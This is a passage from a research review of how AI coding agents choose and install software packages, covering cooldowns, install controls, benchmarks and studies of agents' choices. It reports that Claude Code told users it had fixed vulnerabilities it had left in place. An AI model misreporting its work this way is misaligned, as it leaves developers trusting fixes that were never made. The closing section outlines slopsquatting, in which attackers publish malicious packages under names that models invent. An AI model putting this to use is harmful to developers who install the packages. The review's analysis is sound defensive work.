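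That last finding suggests that a delay of three or seven days matters less than the argument implies. Sharma and colleagues themselves cite an industry report in which the median dependency was 278 days behind its latest major version, and a version that a model learned in training can easily be months old.

Paterson raises a different objection in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*: people who wait depend on people who don't. If everyone waited a week, the first victims would appear a week later. The objection is weaker if scanners catch attacks before victims do. Scanners can examine a release without anyone installing it, and Paterson concedes that they are getting good. Santos-Grueiro's removal times do not separate attacks that scanners caught from attacks that victims reported. Paterson would rather have the registry hold every new release in a queue before distributing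 it, as the Linux distribution Debian does for 2 to 10 days. This would protect everybody, including developers who install something outside a project, where the project's cooldown doesn't apply. npm has moved a little in this direction with staged publishing, an option that makes a release public only after a second approval.

The two rules are most useful in different ecosystems, which narrows the dispute in practice. Agents took the newest release every time on npm and PyPI, so a malicious release would reach them fastest there, and the major installers for both now support cooldowns. Agents took old versions on GitHub Actions and Maven. Nesbitt found no discussion of a cooldown for Maven, and Dependabot's cooldown for GitHub Actions counts from the date of the underlying commit, so a release published yesterday can pass if the commit is old. Go has only a proposal for a cooldown, and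 Cargo's is still experimental.

A hook could combine the rules by requiring the newest release that is at least a few days old, unless that release has a known vulnerability. Hex, the package manager for Elixir, already makes a similar exception, lifting the cooldown when the version in the lockfile has been retired or has a security advisory. The combined rule seems a better default than either rule alone, though nobody has tested it on coding agents.

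Until then, teams that use both rules should check how they interact. pnpm 11 waits one day by default before installing a new release, but Santos-Grueiro notes that this default is loose and allows a younger release if no older one matches the request. YUL recommends an exact pin on the latest release. If that release came out this morning, pnpm still installs it, because nothing older matches the pin. If the team sets the cooldown explicitly, pnpm enforces it strictly and the installation fails, while YUL rejects any older pin. An open-ended range satisfies both programs, because YUL accepts it and pnpm can resolve it to an older release.

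Open-ended version ranges can let in code that nobody reviewed. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep in which a Python script declared a dependency without a version. When a reviewer read the script, the package was harmless or did not yet exist. Later runs fetched whatever the attacker had published since. A lockfile prevents this by fixing the version that the team reviewed.

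### Controls on the installation itself

A cooldown reduces the chance that an agent downloads a malicious release. Other controls limit what such a release can do once downloaded, or restrict which packages an agent may install.

npm's decision to disable install scripts belongs to the first group. GitHub explains that attackers use these scripts to steal credentials immediately, without waiting for an app to load the package. pnpm had made the same change in January 2025, eighteen months earlier, according to blog.stephane-robert.info. npm 12 also stops fetching dependencies from Git repositories and web addresses unless the developer allows it, as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) confirms. The Git route was dangerous because a dependency could include a configuration file that replaced the Git program itself, which let it run code even with scripts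 turned off.

Blocking scripts also affects packages that need a build step, such as bcrypt. GitHub recommends listing the blocked scripts with `npm approve-scripts --allow-scripts-pending`, approving the trusted ones and committing the resulting list. This records a previously hidden decision in `package.json`, where a reviewer can question it. But an agent with shell access can approve a script as easily as a person can, and Nesbitt argues that agents cannot tell whether a script is legitimate. A team that agrees with him could use a hook to block the approval command and leave the decision to a developer.

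Nesbitt also proposes that agents install only from approved registries and a vetted list of packages, with a person reviewing anything new. Such a list would block a hallucinated package name whether or not an attacker had registered it, which neither YUL nor a short cooldown can do. He acknowledges the friction but thinks agents tolerate it better than people, which is true of waiting and retrying. It is less true of a vetted list, because someone has to examine each new package before the agent can continue, and a team under pressure may start approving everything. He would also run installations in a sandbox without access to passwords or keys, so that a bad package couldn't steal them even if nobody recognised it as bad.

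pnpm offers a further control, which refuses a release if it carries weaker evidence of its origin than earlier releases of the same package. The evidence may be, for instance, a signed record of the automated process that built it. Santos-Grueiro measured both the benefit and the cost. The policy flagged 17 of his 41 malicious releases, including all five that outlasted a one-day cooldown. By his estimate, though, the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past it by adding evidence of their own.

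It also blocked installation of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages and 76 of 997 recently updated ones. A single release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. A maintainer had published this security fix by hand for an older version line, so it lacked the evidence that newer versions carried. Developers respond to such blocks with exemptions. Exempting one exact version does little harm, but 290 public repositories exempted entire packages. Exempting all of axios to install the maintainers' 0.30.3 would also have allowed the attacker's 0.30.4.

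## The case for testing agents on the packages they choose

A hook corrects an agent's choice after it is made. Singla and colleagues want agents to choose better in the first place, and they think the usual benchmarks are part of why agents don't. SWE-bench, for example, gives a model a real GitHub issue and runs the project's tests on the resulting patch. A company that tunes its agent to do well on such benchmarks can't tell from the score whether the agent duplicated a package or pinned a flawed release.

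### DepDec-Bench

As a remedy, Singla and colleagues propose DepDec-Bench, a benchmark for dependency decisions. So far it is only a design, with two tracks, four families of tasks, a set of metrics and a roadmap. They have not run an agent on it.

The metrics cover the reuse of existing packages, restraint in adding new ones and the selection of safe versions. Suppose, in a variant of the login request, that the app already uses NextAuth.js and the developer asks for a separate login page for administrators. An agent that installs another authentication package would do badly on reuse, even if every test passed. If it also installed a package to generate random session identifiers, which Node.js can generate itself, it would do badly on restraint. If it pinned either package to a release with a published flaw, it would do badly on version selection.

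Version selection is the easiest of these to score, because public databases list releases with known flaws. The benchmark only has to set a cutoff date, since new flaws may be found later. Scoring reuse and restraint takes more judgment. An agent that never added a package would score perfectly on restraint, even if it wrote its own password hashing. A restraint score therefore means little unless the benchmark also examines the code the agent wrote instead of adding a package.

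### What agents and people chose

The evidence that agents choose badly comes from a field study that Singla and colleagues first published in January 2026 as *Understanding Security Risks of AI Agents' Dependency Updates*. The version that proposes the benchmark reports the same study under a different title.

The data come from AIDev, a collection of pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced the collection, with a sample of human pull requests for comparison. Singla and colleagues took 33,596 agent and 6,618 human pull requests, compared each manifest before and after the change, and extracted 117,062 dependency additions, updates and removals across seven ecosystems. For every package that a pull request added or updated, they checked whether that version already had a published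 security advisory when the pull request was opened.

| Measure | Agents | People | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-vulnerable version chosen | 924 of 37,574 (2.46%) | 659 of 40,110 (1.64%) | Dependencies added or updated |
| Major upgrade needed to repair it | 340 of 924 (36.8%) | 85 of 659 (12.9%) | Vulnerable choices |
| Vulnerable version removed | 826 of 53,277 (1.55%) | 1,975 of 63,785 (3.10%) | All dependency changes |
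| Net effect | 98 more | 1,316 fewer | Vulnerable choices set against removals |

A major upgrade changes the first number of the version, which by convention means that existing code may break. Singla and colleagues call the last row a net increase or reduction in vulnerabilities, but it counts vulnerable dependencies, so a package with three published flaws counts once. They counted the changes that pull requests proposed, whether or not the project merged them.

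A patched version was available for most of the vulnerable choices (87% for agents and 83% for people), so checking the advisories could have prevented those choices.

### Whether agents and people had comparable work

Agents opened five times as many pull requests as people, but this does not explain the net totals, because agents made fewer dependency changes overall. The average agent pull request contained 1.6 dependency changes, while the average human pull request contained 9.6. If agents had made as many changes as people, with their rates unchanged, they would have added a net 117 vulnerable dependencies instead of 98.

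About two-thirds of the difference in net effect per change arises because people removed vulnerable versions twice as often as agents did. Even if people had chosen vulnerable versions as often as agents, they would still have finished with a reduction of about 870. But how often someone removes a vulnerable version depends heavily on their task. A developer who opens a pull request to clear a security alert will remove one, while an agent asked to add a login probably won't. The net totals therefore reflect who had the repair work more than who chooses well.

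Singla and colleagues accept that agents and people may have had different tasks, so they use the human figures only as context and run no statistical test on the main comparison. They checked the size of the tasks only by counting lines changed. The medians were similar, at 72 added lines for agents and 62 for people, but the largest quarter of human pull requests added at least 534 lines, compared with 254 for agents.

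A second difficulty is that some of the pull requests counted as human came from programs. To assemble the human sample, Li and colleagues excluded pull requests by coding agents but did not mention excluding other bots. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, inspected AIDev's human pull requests and removed 1,044 that bots or AI agents had created, which left 5,574. The two groups total 6,618, the same size as Singla and colleagues' human group, so roughly one in six pull requests in that group seem to have come from programs.

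Duma and colleagues do not report which bots these were. *Who Said CVE?* (2026) collected pull requests that cite vulnerability identifiers from the same repositories. The update bots Dependabot and Renovate had 3,906 and 899 occurrences, while no other bot reached 100. If many of the 1,044 were theirs, they would have raised the human repair rate and probably lowered the rate of vulnerable choices. Any coding agents among the 1,044 might have had the opposite effect. Rerunning the analysis without the 1,044 would show how much they changed the results.

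The agent and human pull requests also came largely from different repositories. Duma and colleagues found that only 9,616 of the 33,596 agent pull requests came from repositories that also appear in the human sample. *VeeReview* (2026) judged AIDev's human comparison group unsuitable and built its own, but still found no eligible match in the same repository for 2,194 of 3,760 agent pull requests. Older projects are more likely to be tied to old versions, so differences between repositories could lead agents and humans to choose vulnerable versions at different rates even if their judgment were the same.

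### Which agents, and when

Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026), in *AIDev*, give 1 August 2025 as the cutoff of the enlarged dataset, so none of the pull requests came from the models that later experiments tested. The agents are also very unevenly represented. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) breaks the pull requests down by agent, and the shares of dependency changes are Singla and colleagues' own:

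| Agent | Pull requests | Share of agents' dependency changes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 23.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 33.5% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 29.6% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 10.6% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 2.7% |

So the comparison mostly describes Copilot and Devin in the first seven months of 2025. Codex contributed nearly two-thirds of the pull requests but less than a quarter of the dependency changes, and all of its pull requests came from the eleven weeks after its release in May. There is very little data on Claude Code, the agent in most of the experiments described so far. *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) adds that the repositories in AIDev are early adopters, since each had agent activity before the end of July 2025.

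For these reasons, 2.46% is a poor estimate of what an agent does today, though they don't make the study wrong about its period. The current rate could be higher or lower.

### How much the gap matters

The gap is 0.82 percentage points, or about eight more vulnerable choices for every thousand packages added or updated. A team that adds or updates a hundred packages a year would expect less than one extra vulnerable choice. The agents' rate is about 50% higher than the human rate, which amounts to a lot of packages across all of GitHub, but more than 97% of choices in both groups had no known flaw.

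Chance would rarely produce such a gap if the choices were independent, but they are not, because one pull request can set up a whole project and add dozens of packages at once.

Without the choices that require a major upgrade to repair, the rates for agents and people are close, at 1.55% and 1.43%. Most of the gap therefore comes from packages on an old major version line. Agents may choose these because they type version numbers from memory, as Sharma and colleagues later saw them do in some ecosystems, or because they more often work on old projects. The field data cannot separate the two explanations.

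These choices are also the most likely to leave a flaw in place. Singla and colleagues read manifests, and 71.8% of the changes they extracted were in npm, where a manifest usually declares a caret range. A project whose range starts at a flawed release may therefore still install a later fix, unless the fix is in the next major version.

The difference is even smaller for critical advisories. Agents' vulnerable choices involved 290 of them and people's involved 305, almost the same rate per package added or updated. The agents' excess is in the high and moderate categories. An advisory also does not prove that an attacker can reach the flaw in a particular app, and Singla and colleagues did not try to measure this.

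### A conflicting count

Another study of the same dataset found far fewer package additions. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 of the pull requests, in four languages. Agents imported libraries in 29.5% of them but added a new dependency in only 1.3%. The study counted 2,128 additions in total, whereas Singla and colleagues' percentages imply about 24,000.

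The narrower choice of languages explains some of this but not the figures for JavaScript and TypeScript. Twist and Zhang found just 95 new dependencies for those languages, in 9 of 7,480 pull requests, although npm dominates Singla and colleagues' data. Nine pull requests with about ten additions each look like newly created projects, so Twist and Zhang's parser may have missed single lines added to existing manifests. Singla and colleagues' method could overcount. If someone moves a manifest to another folder, for instance, a comparison of files may register every package in it as removed and added again. Neither paper resolves the conflict, and the 2.46% is also uncertain because its denominator includes all those additions.

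If Twist and Zhang are even roughly right, agents in existing projects mostly use the packages already there, and adding too many packages is not their main failing. The packages the agents did add were mostly for testing and development, such as pytest and xUnit. A flaw in one of these usually puts users at less risk than a flaw in a package that runs in the product.

The two teams also disagree about what a good choice is. Twist and Zhang praise agents for "strong version hygiene" because 75% of the new dependencies specified a version. But a version recalled from memory counts as specified, and it may be an old release that Singla and colleagues would mark as vulnerable. Leaving the version out normally installs the latest release. Anyone writing DepDec-Bench tasks would have to decide which behaviour to reward.

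### Benchmarks that have been run

Two benchmarks from 2026 test agents on upgrading packages. They show what a score based only on passing tests can miss, though neither requires an agent to choose a package for a new feature.

*VulnBump* (Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 307 upgrades meant to remove known vulnerabilities from 43 real repositories. An attempt passes only if the dependencies install, a new scan no longer detects the targeted vulnerabilities, the project builds, and every test that passed before still passes. The paper compares three agents running Claude Sonnet 5.5: Claude Code alone, Claude Code given the results of a security scan, and a specialised agent. Scored only on installation, build and tests, all three passed between 92.8% and 93.8% of the upgrades. When the targeted vulnerabilities also had to be gone, the rates were 59.6%, 77.5% and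 90.2% respectively.

This supports Singla and colleagues' argument better than their own field study does. A benchmark that only ran tests would have ranked the three agents equally and would not have shown that Claude Code by itself left the vulnerability in place in 107 of its 124 failures. In 70 of those 107, it reported that it had fixed the vulnerability.

The ranking needs more caution because Pasiunaite and colleagues mostly work at Snyk, which sells both the specialised agent and the scanner used to decide which agents pass. An agent given Snyk's findings has an obvious advantage when Snyk's scanner marks the results. The comparison between scoring with and without the scan is less affected, although it still relies on Snyk's list of flawed versions.

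*Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can repair code that an upgrade breaks. Its benchmark, DepBench, contains 203 tasks drawn from pull requests in which a bot raised a package's version and a developer then had to repair the project. The agent receives the upgrade instruction, and hidden tests check whether the upgrade works. The best combination of agent and model, GitHub's Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5, solved 100 tasks, and all ten combinations failed on the same 65 tasks. The benchmark does not measure whether the upgrade was a good idea.

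Both sets of results help explain why vulnerable choices that need a major upgrade are hard to fix. In VulnBump, Claude Code by itself passed 70% of the smaller upgrades but only 42% of the major ones. An agent that imports an old major version today may well be unable to upgrade it later.

Sharma and colleagues' 60 tasks are closer to an ordinary feature request, but they test only whether the declared version is the latest. DepDec-Bench differs from all of these in scoring reuse and restraint, which are also the hardest to score. VulnBump's tasks have no single right answer, but it can accept any version that removes the flaw and keeps the project working. There is no such neutral test when an agent adds a second login package, so someone has to judge whether the first would have been enough.

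It is unclear whether better benchmarks would lead to better choices. Singla and colleagues' data show what agents chose, but not that benchmarks caused those choices, and outdated training data could explain much of the same pattern. Luo and colleagues offer a little evidence that better benchmarks would help. After studying why agents failed on DepBench, they wrote a skill, a reusable set of instructions, that tells an agent to consult migration guides, update affected code throughout the project and test the result. The skill raised the number of solved tasks by 15.0% for Copilot CLI and 6.1% for Codex, but they tested it on the same benchmark they had used to design it.

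They also found that scores depend on both the model and the harness. GPT-5.5 solved 100 tasks in Copilot CLI but only 70 in Claude Code. A team would therefore learn little from a good DepDec-Bench result about how the same model performs in a different harness.

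## What decides the choice: wording, model habits or the existing project

The evidence so far suggests that the existing project narrows the options and the model's habits usually decide among the rest. Rephrasing a request changes little unless the new words add a requirement. This matters because the prompt is the easiest of the three for a team to change. It can't retrain the model and won't switch web frameworks to get a better login package, but reviewing prompts helps only if they affect the choice. The ranking is tentative because the main study that varied all three factors used only new projects and recorded what the agent recommended, not what it installed.

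### Recommendations, not installations

Much of the evidence comes from Amplifying's February 2026 study of Claude Code. The researchers wrote 100 prompts, five phrasings for each of 20 categories such as databases, payments and testing, and named no tool in any of them. They ran the prompts in four small, new projects: a Next.js app, a FastAPI service, a React app without its own server, and a Node.js command-line tool. Not every category suited every project. They tested three models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6), ran each combination three times, and reset the project after each response. This produced 2,430 responses.

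The researchers recorded what Claude Code recommended, although their introduction says they recorded what it installed. Another instance of Claude Code read each response and extracted the main tool it recommended. It identified a tool in 2,073 responses (85.3%). In most of the others, the agent had asked a question or requested permission to proceed. Some prompts asked for advice ("i need a database, what should i use") and some for work ("add user authentication"), so the agent had already acted on some of its recommendations, but the study did not count those separately. The researchers checked 50 extractions by hand and judged about 85% of them correct. If that rate holds throughout, roughly 300 of the 2,073 extractions are wrong.

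A model's recommendation can differ from the code it writes. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) asked eight older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to list the best programming languages for five projects and, separately, to write the initial code. Only 7 of the 40 top recommendations matched the language the model used most. Agreement on libraries was also low, though in some projects the test could hardly have detected agreement. For example, every model built the database project almost entirely on SQLAlchemy, which left no ranking to compare. The gap is probably smaller in Amplifying's data, because many responses contained the recommendation and the code together.

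### Model habits

Twist and colleagues mainly wanted to know which libraries models use when nobody names one. They gave the eight models 525 Python tasks, and all eight used NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib most. NumPy appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions didn't use it. The prompt's instruction to use an external library may explain some of this, although other versions of the instruction gave similar results. Each model used 32 to 39 libraries, about as many as the 34 in the reference solutions to the same tasks, though Twist and colleagues saw this as a lack of diversity.

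The open-ended projects are better evidence of a habit. When asked for a web server, the models used Flask, which dates from 2010, in 88% of responses and FastAPI, which was gaining users faster, in 9%.

Amplifying found that newer models' picks were similarly concentrated. GitHub Actions received 152 of 162 picks for automated testing and release, Stripe 64 of 70 for payments, and shadcn/ui 64 of 71 for interface components. All 86 picks for hosting a JavaScript app went to Vercel. Several of these are hosted services, though choosing Stripe also adds its npm package to the project. shadcn/ui copies its components into the project's source code, so a reviewer who reads only the manifest may miss them.

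Differences between models are the clearest sign of a habit, because the prompts, projects and harness stayed the same. On the Next.js app, Sonnet 4.5 recommended Prisma, a package for working with databases, in 79% of its usable answers. Opus 4.5 recommended it in 40%, and Opus 4.6 never did. All the other answers named a newer package, Drizzle. Each figure is based on at most 15 answers, but a fall from 79% to zero is unlikely to be chance. Amplifying reports a similar change for background jobs on the FastAPI service, where Sonnet 4.5 always recommended Celery and Opus 4.6 never did.

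Amplifying attributes these changes to newer training data. That is plausible, but something else probably contributes too, because Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 belong to the same generation and still differed by almost 40 percentage points on Prisma.

Amplifying's headline figure is that all three models agreed on the top tool in 18 of 20 categories, but its breakdown by project shows less agreement, in 38 of 54 combinations of project and category. Model habits have kept changing since the study. In Amplifying's July 2026 edition, *What Fable Actually Chooses*, Claude Fable 5 recommended GitHub Actions and Stripe every time, but TanStack Query had replaced Zustand as the leading choice for managing an app's state. A team that upgrades its model may therefore get different packages from the same prompts.

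Switching to another company's agent can have the same effect. In *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, Ong (2026) compared Claude Code running Opus 4.6 with Codex running GPT-5.3, using 60 prompts in 12 categories and five projects. He too recorded recommendations, and a manual review found a clear pick in 1,452 of 1,470 responses. The two agents had the same top answer in 7 of the 12 categories. In six of those, both most often chose to write the code without a third-party tool, and in the seventh they chose Grafana, which people use to search and view logs.

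Two of the differences coincide with ownership, with each agent more often recommending a product its own developer owns. Codex recommended OpenAI's Statsig, a service for feature flags (switches that turn a feature on for some users), in 20 of 75 responses. Claude Code mentioned Statsig in 21 but never as its first choice. Claude Code recommended Anthropic's Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in 19 of 30 responses, while Codex did so in 4.

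Ong warns against treating this as evidence of deliberate steering, since differences in training data or documentation could produce the same pattern. He also included both categories because of the acquisitions, so the two gaps are weak evidence of how common such gaps are. Testing models from before the acquisitions would show whether the preferences already existed then.

The agents Ong compared differed in both model and harness, though he describes the agent as the only variable. In the sample responses he prints, Codex lists the web pages it used and Claude Code lists none. Some of the apparent difference in the models' habits may therefore come from how often each agent searches the web.

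### The existing project

Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* reports that the leading choice changed with the project's stack (its language and frameworks) in 13 of 20 categories. Many of these changes were unavoidable because a Python project can't import a JavaScript package.

The Next.js and React apps in Amplifying's February study make a fairer comparison because both are written in TypeScript. PostgreSQL led the database recommendations for the Next.js app with 90%, while Supabase, a hosted database with built-in login and file storage, led those for the React app with 70%. The top login choice also differed, but the top choices for testing and email were the same in both apps. The React app has no server, so a hosted service that a browser can call directly suits it. At least some of the difference therefore reflects what each project needed.

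An apparent default may not carry over to another project. Claude Code used Express in all three chatbots it built for Konrad and colleagues, but none of the 119 picks for handling requests in Amplifying's study were Express. Amplifying's projects already had frameworks, and two of these, Next.js and FastAPI, could handle requests themselves.

Harness instructions also favour what a project already has. Ong's *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* quotes an extracted copy of Claude Code's system prompt, which tells the model to "use existing libraries and utilities" and never to assume that a library is available, however well known. The prompt recommends no product. Ong points out that a new project has nothing to reuse, so the model's choice then depends on its training.

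Amplifying tested only new projects, so its results probably overstate how much model habits matter in an established codebase. Twist and Zhang's finding that agents rarely add libraries supports this, although it conflicts with Singla and colleagues' count. The machine an agent runs on also affects its choice. Ong notes that Codex's cloud sandbox disabled network access while the agent worked, which would leave it only the packages already installed.

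The project and the agent also interact. In Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026), a slide version of Ong's comparison, a breakdown by project shows these leading choices:

| Task | Project | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled jobs | Next.js | Vercel Cron | Vercel Cron |
| Scheduled jobs | FastAPI | cron, from the operating system | APScheduler |
| Scheduled jobs | Go | cron, from the operating system | Its own code |
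| Scheduled jobs | Rails | whenever | Solid Queue |
| Rate limiting | Next.js | Its own code or Upstash | Upstash |
| Rate limiting | FastAPI | Its own code or Redis | Redis or slowapi |
| Rate limiting | Go | Its own code | Redis |
| Rate limiting | Rails | Rack::Attack | Rack::Attack |

The choice of agent hardly matters when a framework has an obvious tool for the task. Claude Code and Codex both chose Vercel Cron in at least 80% of cases on Next.js, and Rack::Attack in at least 73% on Rails. But on FastAPI, Claude Code recommended APScheduler for scheduled jobs 93% of the time, while Codex's most common answer reached only 33%. The slides deliberately show categories that vary a lot between projects, with about 15 answers per agent in each project, so they are better for illustrating how agent and project interact than for measuring the size of the effect.

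### Wording

Amplifying came closest to testing wording directly, using five phrasings in each category. On average, 76% of phrasings led to the same top tool, which shows that phrasing had limited influence. Ong concludes that training data matters more than phrasing, but the projects also stayed the same, so they could explain the stability equally well.

Chance explains some of the remaining 24%. With the same prompt and project, a model named the same tool in all three runs only 73% of the time. The categories that seemed most sensitive to phrasing, such as caching and background jobs, were also among the least repeatable. For login, the top answer was the same under all five phrasings.

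The choice of package manager is an exception, because the wording apparently did decide it. Repeated runs agreed 93% of the time, but only three of the five phrasings led to the same tool. In both the Next.js and React apps, all three models recommended pnpm in exactly 60% of their answers, as would be expected if three phrasings always led to pnpm and the other two never did.

Rewording a prompt can also change what the developer is asking for. One prompt in Ong's comparison combines a question about which JavaScript runtime to use with "is there something faster than what we have". Claude Code recommended Bun, citing its speed. A reviewer who wants to influence the choice should therefore look for missing or accidental requirements rather than spend much time on synonyms.

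Armature, a company that sells growth services to makers of developer tools, tested four styles of briefing. Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026), a blog post about the test, describes them:

- A "vibe coder" describes a symptom, such as "payments keep failing".
- A junior engineer names the desired result and the category of tool.
- A senior engineer gives specific requirements and constraints.
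- An enterprise engineer adds compliance and procurement terms.

Armature generated 1,163 prompts in these styles for Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and the agents wrote and ran the code. Pinggy's post gives no results for the individual styles, so it does not show whether they led to different picks. Any differences would also be hard to attribute to wording alone, because the styles differ in what they request as well as in how they request it. A Gemini model played the developer in each session, and the agents chose Cloudflare's R2 storage more often when this simulated developer objected to the cost. The objection added a requirement, as the request for a faster runtime did.

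Armature's main result is that three agents given the same task all picked the same vendor in only 42% of cases. In Amplifying's study, three runs of a single agent agreed 73% of the time, so chance alone probably does not explain the disagreement between agents, although the two studies used different tasks. Pinggy reports that Codex searched the web in 94% of sessions and Claude Code in about 30%, which supports the suspicion that the harness and its tools account for part of the difference.

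These figures should be treated with caution. Armature describes the research as part of its work on influencing agents' choices and getting products picked, so it has an interest in showing that those choices can be influenced. It kept 5,292 of 16,893 sessions for the published dataset, and Pinggy does not explain how Armature selected them. The post also gives the number of codebases as 75 in one place and 51 in another. Amplifying (2026) has a similar interest, since it sells vendors measurements of when agents choose their products.

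The two companies' results can also differ sharply. Armature reports that Neon received 66% of database picks, while Amplifying's *Neon* (2026) reports that it received none of 125 in February and none in July. Neon hosts PostgreSQL databases, and PostgreSQL was the top pick in both of Amplifying's counts, so part of the difference may come from the companies recording the same choice under different names.

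### The same instructions in two architectures

Sagenschneider's October 2026 experiment isolates the effect of instructions better than these surveys do, because every run had to implement the same functions. It measures the structure of the code an agent writes, not the packages it imports.

Claude Opus 4.8 worked through 60 requests, each to add or revise a business rule for incoming records in a sample web application. One version of the application used Spring, a common Java framework, where the agent can add a rule as another statement in an existing method. The other used OfficeFloor, where a rule becomes a new function that a configuration file connects to the rest. Sagenschneider created and maintains OfficeFloor.

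He compared five conditions:

- The agent received only the change request.
- The prompt also asked, in one plain paragraph, for well-structured code.
- An automatic check sent poorly graded changes back for one revision.
- The prompt contained the formula behind the grade.
- A second agent reviewed each change, and the first agent then acted on the review.

With ten runs of each condition in each architecture, the agent produced 6,000 implementations. The total complexity of the finished code varied by only 7% to 20% across all ten combinations, depending on the measure. Where that complexity ended up varied much more. To compare the architectures, Sagenschneider calculated a spread for each measure across the first four conditions:

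spread = (highest condition average − lowest condition average) / mean of the condition averages

One of his measures is the share of all changes that landed in the most-changed file. In Spring, this share was 34% with the bare request and 12% when the prompt contained the formula. In OfficeFloor, it was 11% with the bare request and stayed close to that under the other three conditions. The spread was 110% for Spring and 11% for OfficeFloor. Spring's spread was 2.7 to 10.0 times OfficeFloor's on eleven measures of placement, and 0.6 to 1.1 times on six measures of amount. The eleven placement measures come from the upper end of the results, since the median ratio across all 200 measures was 1.38.

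The same sentence in a prompt can lead an agent to reorganise one codebase and leave another almost unchanged. If package choice also varies this way between projects, a study of wording in a single project can't show how much wording matters in general.

However, OfficeFloor's stability may come partly from the project's guide rather than its architecture. The guide told the agent to build small functions with one responsibility each, while the Spring guide only asked for ordinary conventions. That part of the stability would then be an effect of wording. Sagenschneider acknowledges this and plans to repeat the test with a less prescriptive guide. He also tested only one endpoint with one model, and he chose the reported measures himself. To his credit, he reports that changes to the Spring version were cheaper and faster.

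The second agent's review was the only condition that noticeably affected OfficeFloor's structure. It raised the share of changes in the most-changed file from 11% to 15%.

The request for well-structured code also coincided with more broken rules. Over the last twelve change requests, the share of checkpoints at which every test so far passed fell from 27% to 11% in Spring and from 33% to 5% in OfficeFloor. The agent implemented nearly every new rule correctly but broke earlier ones. Results varied widely between runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Even so, the drop is a reason to test how a general style instruction affects a program's logic before adding it to every prompt.

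### Convergence on popular packages

If agents have strong habits, many projects will end up with the same packages, which has advantages. A widely used package has more people to report its faults, and often more maintainers to fix them. A model is also more likely to use a package correctly if its training data contained many examples of it. Ong quotes Boris Cherny, Claude Code's founding engineer, who said his team built the tool on a stack the model could already use well. Twist and colleagues list reliable code and compatibility among the benefits. For a login, a well-maintained package with many users is usually a better choice than an obscure one.

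When agents converge on the same packages, one flaw or stolen account affects many projects at once, as in the attack on axios. Convergence may also reinforce itself, because the packages agents recommend appear in more of the code that later models train on. Twist and colleagues worry that this could push out newer projects, but Ong concedes that Amplifying has not measured the whole cycle.

Agents don't always converge on the most established packages. Amplifying found no first-choice recommendations for Redux, a long-standing package for managing state, and 57 for the newer Zustand. Opus 4.6's switch from Prisma to Drizzle is another example. People have had less time to find flaws in newer packages, so the argument from wide scrutiny is weaker for them than for pytest or Stripe's library.

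None of these studies shows that agents have made software more uniform, because none gave the same tasks to human developers, who may well favour Stripe just as strongly. They also didn't check whether the recommended packages had more or fewer known flaws than the alternatives. Convergence is also limited because teams that use different agents will often get different packages. Preparing for a compromised release, for example with a cooldown, is a better response to the shared risk than choosing an obscure package.

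### An experiment that would separate the causes

Amplifying's two surveys counted recommendations. They varied the wording, the project and either the model or the whole agent, but never the harness alone. To separate the causes, researchers would need to vary the model, harness, project and wording independently, repeat each combination, and compare the manifest, lockfile and imports before and after each run.

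Adding a login page would be a suitable task. The researchers could prepare three versions of one Next.js app, one without a login package, one with NextAuth.js and one with a less popular alternative. They would then request a separate login page for administrators in three differently worded prompts with the same meaning, and add a requirement, such as support for the company's existing accounts, in a fourth. Testing two models, each in two harnesses, with ten runs per combination would take 480 runs, far fewer than Amplifying's 2,430. Running the same model in different harnesses is practical, since Luo and colleagues did so with GPT-5.5.

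The app with the less popular package would be the most informative. If the existing project determines the choice, agents will reuse that package under every phrasing. If model habit does, they will add NextAuth.js or write their own login, and the two models may differ. If wording does, the choice will vary more between the three phrasings than between repeated runs of the same one. The fourth prompt would show how much adding a real requirement changes the choice.

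This design would show that a model has a habit but not where the habit came from, because outside researchers can't change the model's training data. A partial check would be to turn off web search and test packages released after the model's training ended. The model can't have learned a preference for these packages, so any reuse must come from the project or the prompt.

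## How much risk invented package names still carry

A model can invent a package name through the same process that produces a familiar one. It writes the name a few letters at a time, like any other text, and favours pieces that often followed one another in its training data. For a common task, these pieces usually form a name that appeared thousands of times in that data, but for an unusual task they may form a plausible name for a package that nobody has published.

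### From a plausible name to an attack

*Slopsquatting*, Park's 2025 study for the security company Trend Micro, gives examples of names that models spliced together from familiar words, such as "wave" with "socket" and "token" with "guard". Models did this most when a task called for several new libraries at once. They also borrow names from other languages' registries, or confuse a package with the module inside it. For example, Python programs that use Protocol Buffers, a data format from Google, import a module named `google.protobuf`, but the package is named `protobuf` on PyPI. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model can turn the module's name into an instruction to install `google-protobuf`.

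To prepare a slopsquatting attack, an attacker asks models many ordinary programming questions, collects the package names in their answers that no registry contains, and publishes malicious packages under some of those names. These steps are cheap to carry out. For *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) collected nearly 200,000 model answers for about $1,160, and he points out that neither PyPI nor npm reviews a newcomer's first upload.

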